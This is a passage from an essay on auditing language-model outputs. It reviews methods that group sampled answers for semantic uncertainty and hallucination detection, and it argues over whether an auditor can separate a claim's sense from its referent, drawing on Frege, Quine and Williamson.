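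*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) argues that comparing answers is the weakest step in these methods. A general-purpose text encoder gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs of answers that contradicted each other on the key fact. Entailment models gave an average of only 0.29 to pairs that stated the same fact in different words, such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris".

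They therefore trained an encoder on sampled answers, treating right answers to a question as equivalent to each other and wrong answers as different from right ones. When they used it in place of the entailment model, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726. Across seven methods and 18 combinations of models and datasets, results improved in 120 of 126 cases. This is strong evidence against using small entailment models to compare answers, but weaker evidence against using a large model, as Farquhar and colleagues did with GPT-3.5.

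The training also determines how finely the encoder distinguishes between answers. If the judge that labels the training answers accepts both "Istanbul" and "Constantinople", the encoder learns to group them together. That is right for predicting factual errors, but it would make the encoder a poor tool for finding out whether a model treats the two names differently.

Other methods use rules made for a particular field. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (2025) groups answers that mention mostly the same entities, agree on whether a figure rose or fell, and give numbers within 1% of each other. Under the 1% rule, $209 billion matches $211 billion and $211 billion matches $213 billion, but $209 billion does not match $213 billion. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that grouping methods assume two answers match each other if both match a third. The 1% rule breaks this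 assumption, so the groups may depend on the order in which the program compares the answers.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) avoids this dependence by putting answers in one group whenever a chain of matches connects them. But a single answer such as "Constantinople, now called Istanbul" could join two otherwise separate groups.

Medical answers show how hard it is to write a clear rule for grouping answers by meaning. The prompt in *Calibrated?* (2026) groups answers that recommend the same class of drug and separates answers that recommend different drugs. Atorvastatin and simvastatin are different drugs of the same class, so both rules apply and give opposite results. The paper calls such grouping "inherently underdetermined" and asks only for a reasonable grouping by clinical meaning.

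Even with a clear rule, programs do not group answers exactly as people do. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared the groups produced by several methods with a human rater's groups. Depending on the method and the measure, agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. A difference of a few hundredths in semantic entropy between two models may therefore mean very little, especially if different programs grouped their answers.

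### The case that content can be separated from fact

An auditor might argue as follows:

1. If the way a claim presents things tells her something useful that the fact and the verdict do not, she can separate the claim's content from the fact.
2. It helps her locate errors within a claim.
3. It helps her predict the model's further answers.
4. It helps her tell a false belief from a wrong name.
5. She can therefore separate the content from the fact.

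Premise 2 is true, as the sentence about France's population shows. But she can find the wrong year just by dividing the claim into parts and checking what each part refers to. Russell's propositions also have parts, so a referentialist can find the error just as well. So the premise supports recording more than a verdict, but it doesn't support recording senses.

Premise 3 better supports something like a sense. If a model has not connected "Constantinople" with "Istanbul", an auditor who records the two names separately can predict that it will answer questions about one and fail on the other, while an auditor who records only the city would expect the same answer to both. The first auditor would still need the controls for spelling and synonyms before calling the difference one of sense, and a referentialist would attribute it to guises.

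Premise 4 concerns a different kind of error. Suppose the model's output states that Ankara was the Ottoman capital in 1900. The model may have the wrong city, or the right city under the wrong name. The auditor can ask which strait the capital stood on and which famous domed church it contained. If the answers are "the Bosporus" and "Hagia Sophia", and the model gives the same answers about "Ankara" in other conversations, it has probably attached the wrong name to the right city. If it describes an inland city on the Anatolian plateau, it probably has the wrong city.

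The sentence is false either way, because "Ankara" refers to Ankara in English. But the correction differs, because a wrong name may make every other sentence about the city false, while the wrong city may affect only the claim about the capital. Here too, the auditor is distinguishing two referents, the city the word stands for and the city the model's other answers describe, so she doesn't need two senses for one city.

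Premise 1 is acceptable if "content" covers anything about a claim besides the fact and the verdict. If "content" means what Frege called a thought, the premise is too strong, because a useful difference between two names might belong to a guise rather than to the thought. The argument therefore shows only that an auditor can usefully record how a claim presents things.

### The case against

Someone who thinks the separation fails could reply:

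1. To separate a model's content from the fact, an auditor has to say what the content is.
2. She can state a sense only in her own words.
3. The model's behavior always fits several senses.
4. If the words inherit their meaning from people, no content is specific to the model.
5. Users need to know only whether a claim is true.
6. So she cannot make the separation, and would gain nothing from it.

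Premise 2 is true but proves little. Quine was willing to describe a mouse's fear of a cat with an English sentence, although the mouse knows no English. We likewise report a Czech speaker's beliefs in English without confusing them with the facts. The auditor's wording may add something the model's sentence lacked, so there is good reason to store the original next to her paraphrase. She can also record a difference in sense without stating either sense, by writing that the model answers questions about "Constantinople" and "Istanbul" differently.

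Premise 3 is a version of Quine's argument that translation is indeterminate. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Quine argued that each of these translations can fit everything the speakers say and do if the linguist adjusts her translations of other words.

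An auditor has the same problem with a model's use of "Constantinople". The model's answers may fit "the city on the Bosporus", "the city with Hagia Sophia" and "the city that English writers called Constantinople". She could exclude some of these with further questions, such as which city would be Constantinople if historians had confused two cities and Hagia Sophia stood in the other one. But she cannot ask about every case, and the model may answer such questions inconsistently. A thought log based on internal states might narrow the choice further, although Quine thought that even all the physical facts would not settle a translation.

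His argument applies to reference as well as sense, because a rabbit and a part of a rabbit are different referents. If indeterminacy prevented an auditor from saying how a claim presents a thing, it would also prevent her from saying which thing the claim is about, so she could not state the fact either. The same would be true of claims by human authors. She also doesn't need a complete translation. To check for double-counted recommendations, she only has to know that a reader could take "Wynn" and "Penhale" for two people.

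Premise 4 confuses the model's content with the content of the sentence. If "Constantinople" has a sense in English, an auditor can distinguish that sense from the city even when the model only inherited the word. The premise is therefore a good objection to reading a model's beliefs directly from its wording, but not to separating a text's sense from the fact it states.

Premise 5 is mostly right. Someone who asks a chatbot for the Ottoman capital wants the right city, and it doesn't matter to her if the checker ignores which name the chatbot used. But the investor who read a true sentence about the largest shareholder still needed to know that the praise came from the chief executive. A developer repairing a model also needs to know whether it will make the same mistake when a different name is used for the same thing.

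The case against separation is therefore strongest when someone claims to have found the one sense a model attaches to a name, which an auditor rarely has to do.

### Which grain an audit needs

| Purpose of the audit | Grain | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Check the facts in an article | referent | an identifier for each thing, and evidence for any doubtful identity |
| Measure uncertainty about which city, person or date is the answer | referent | groups of answers that pick out the same thing |
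| Check a summary of testimony or an interview | sense | the speaker's words, and whether each new description is one she would accept |
| Find true but misleading claims | sense | the description, and what the intended readers know |
| Test whether a model connects two names | sense, with controls for wording | answers under each name, and under spelling variants and synonyms |
| Check quotations or look for copied text | wording | the exact string |
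| Compare a model's claims over time | referent | the thing, place and date that each claim is about |

A referentialist can use the same table if she reads "sense" as "guise".

The last row needs care because the same wording can state different facts at different times. Williamson imagines a shipwrecked sailor who keeps track of the date. His probability today for "Today is my birthday" should match his probability yesterday for "Tomorrow will be my birthday", not his probability yesterday for "Today is my birthday". Likewise, a model that names two different people as "the current prime minister" in two different years may be right both times.

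Senses private to the model would not help with this comparison either. As Williamson describes such a view, someone who learns that furze is gorse changes the senses she attaches to the words, so she can't use her old senses to describe her new beliefs. If a model's senses changed in the same way when developers updated it, its old and new claims about the same city would share no senses.

When several of these audits use the same outputs, the auditor should store the exact text of each output and the question that produced it. She can group "Istanbul" with "Constantinople" later, but if she has kept only an identifier for the city, she cannot find out which name the model used.
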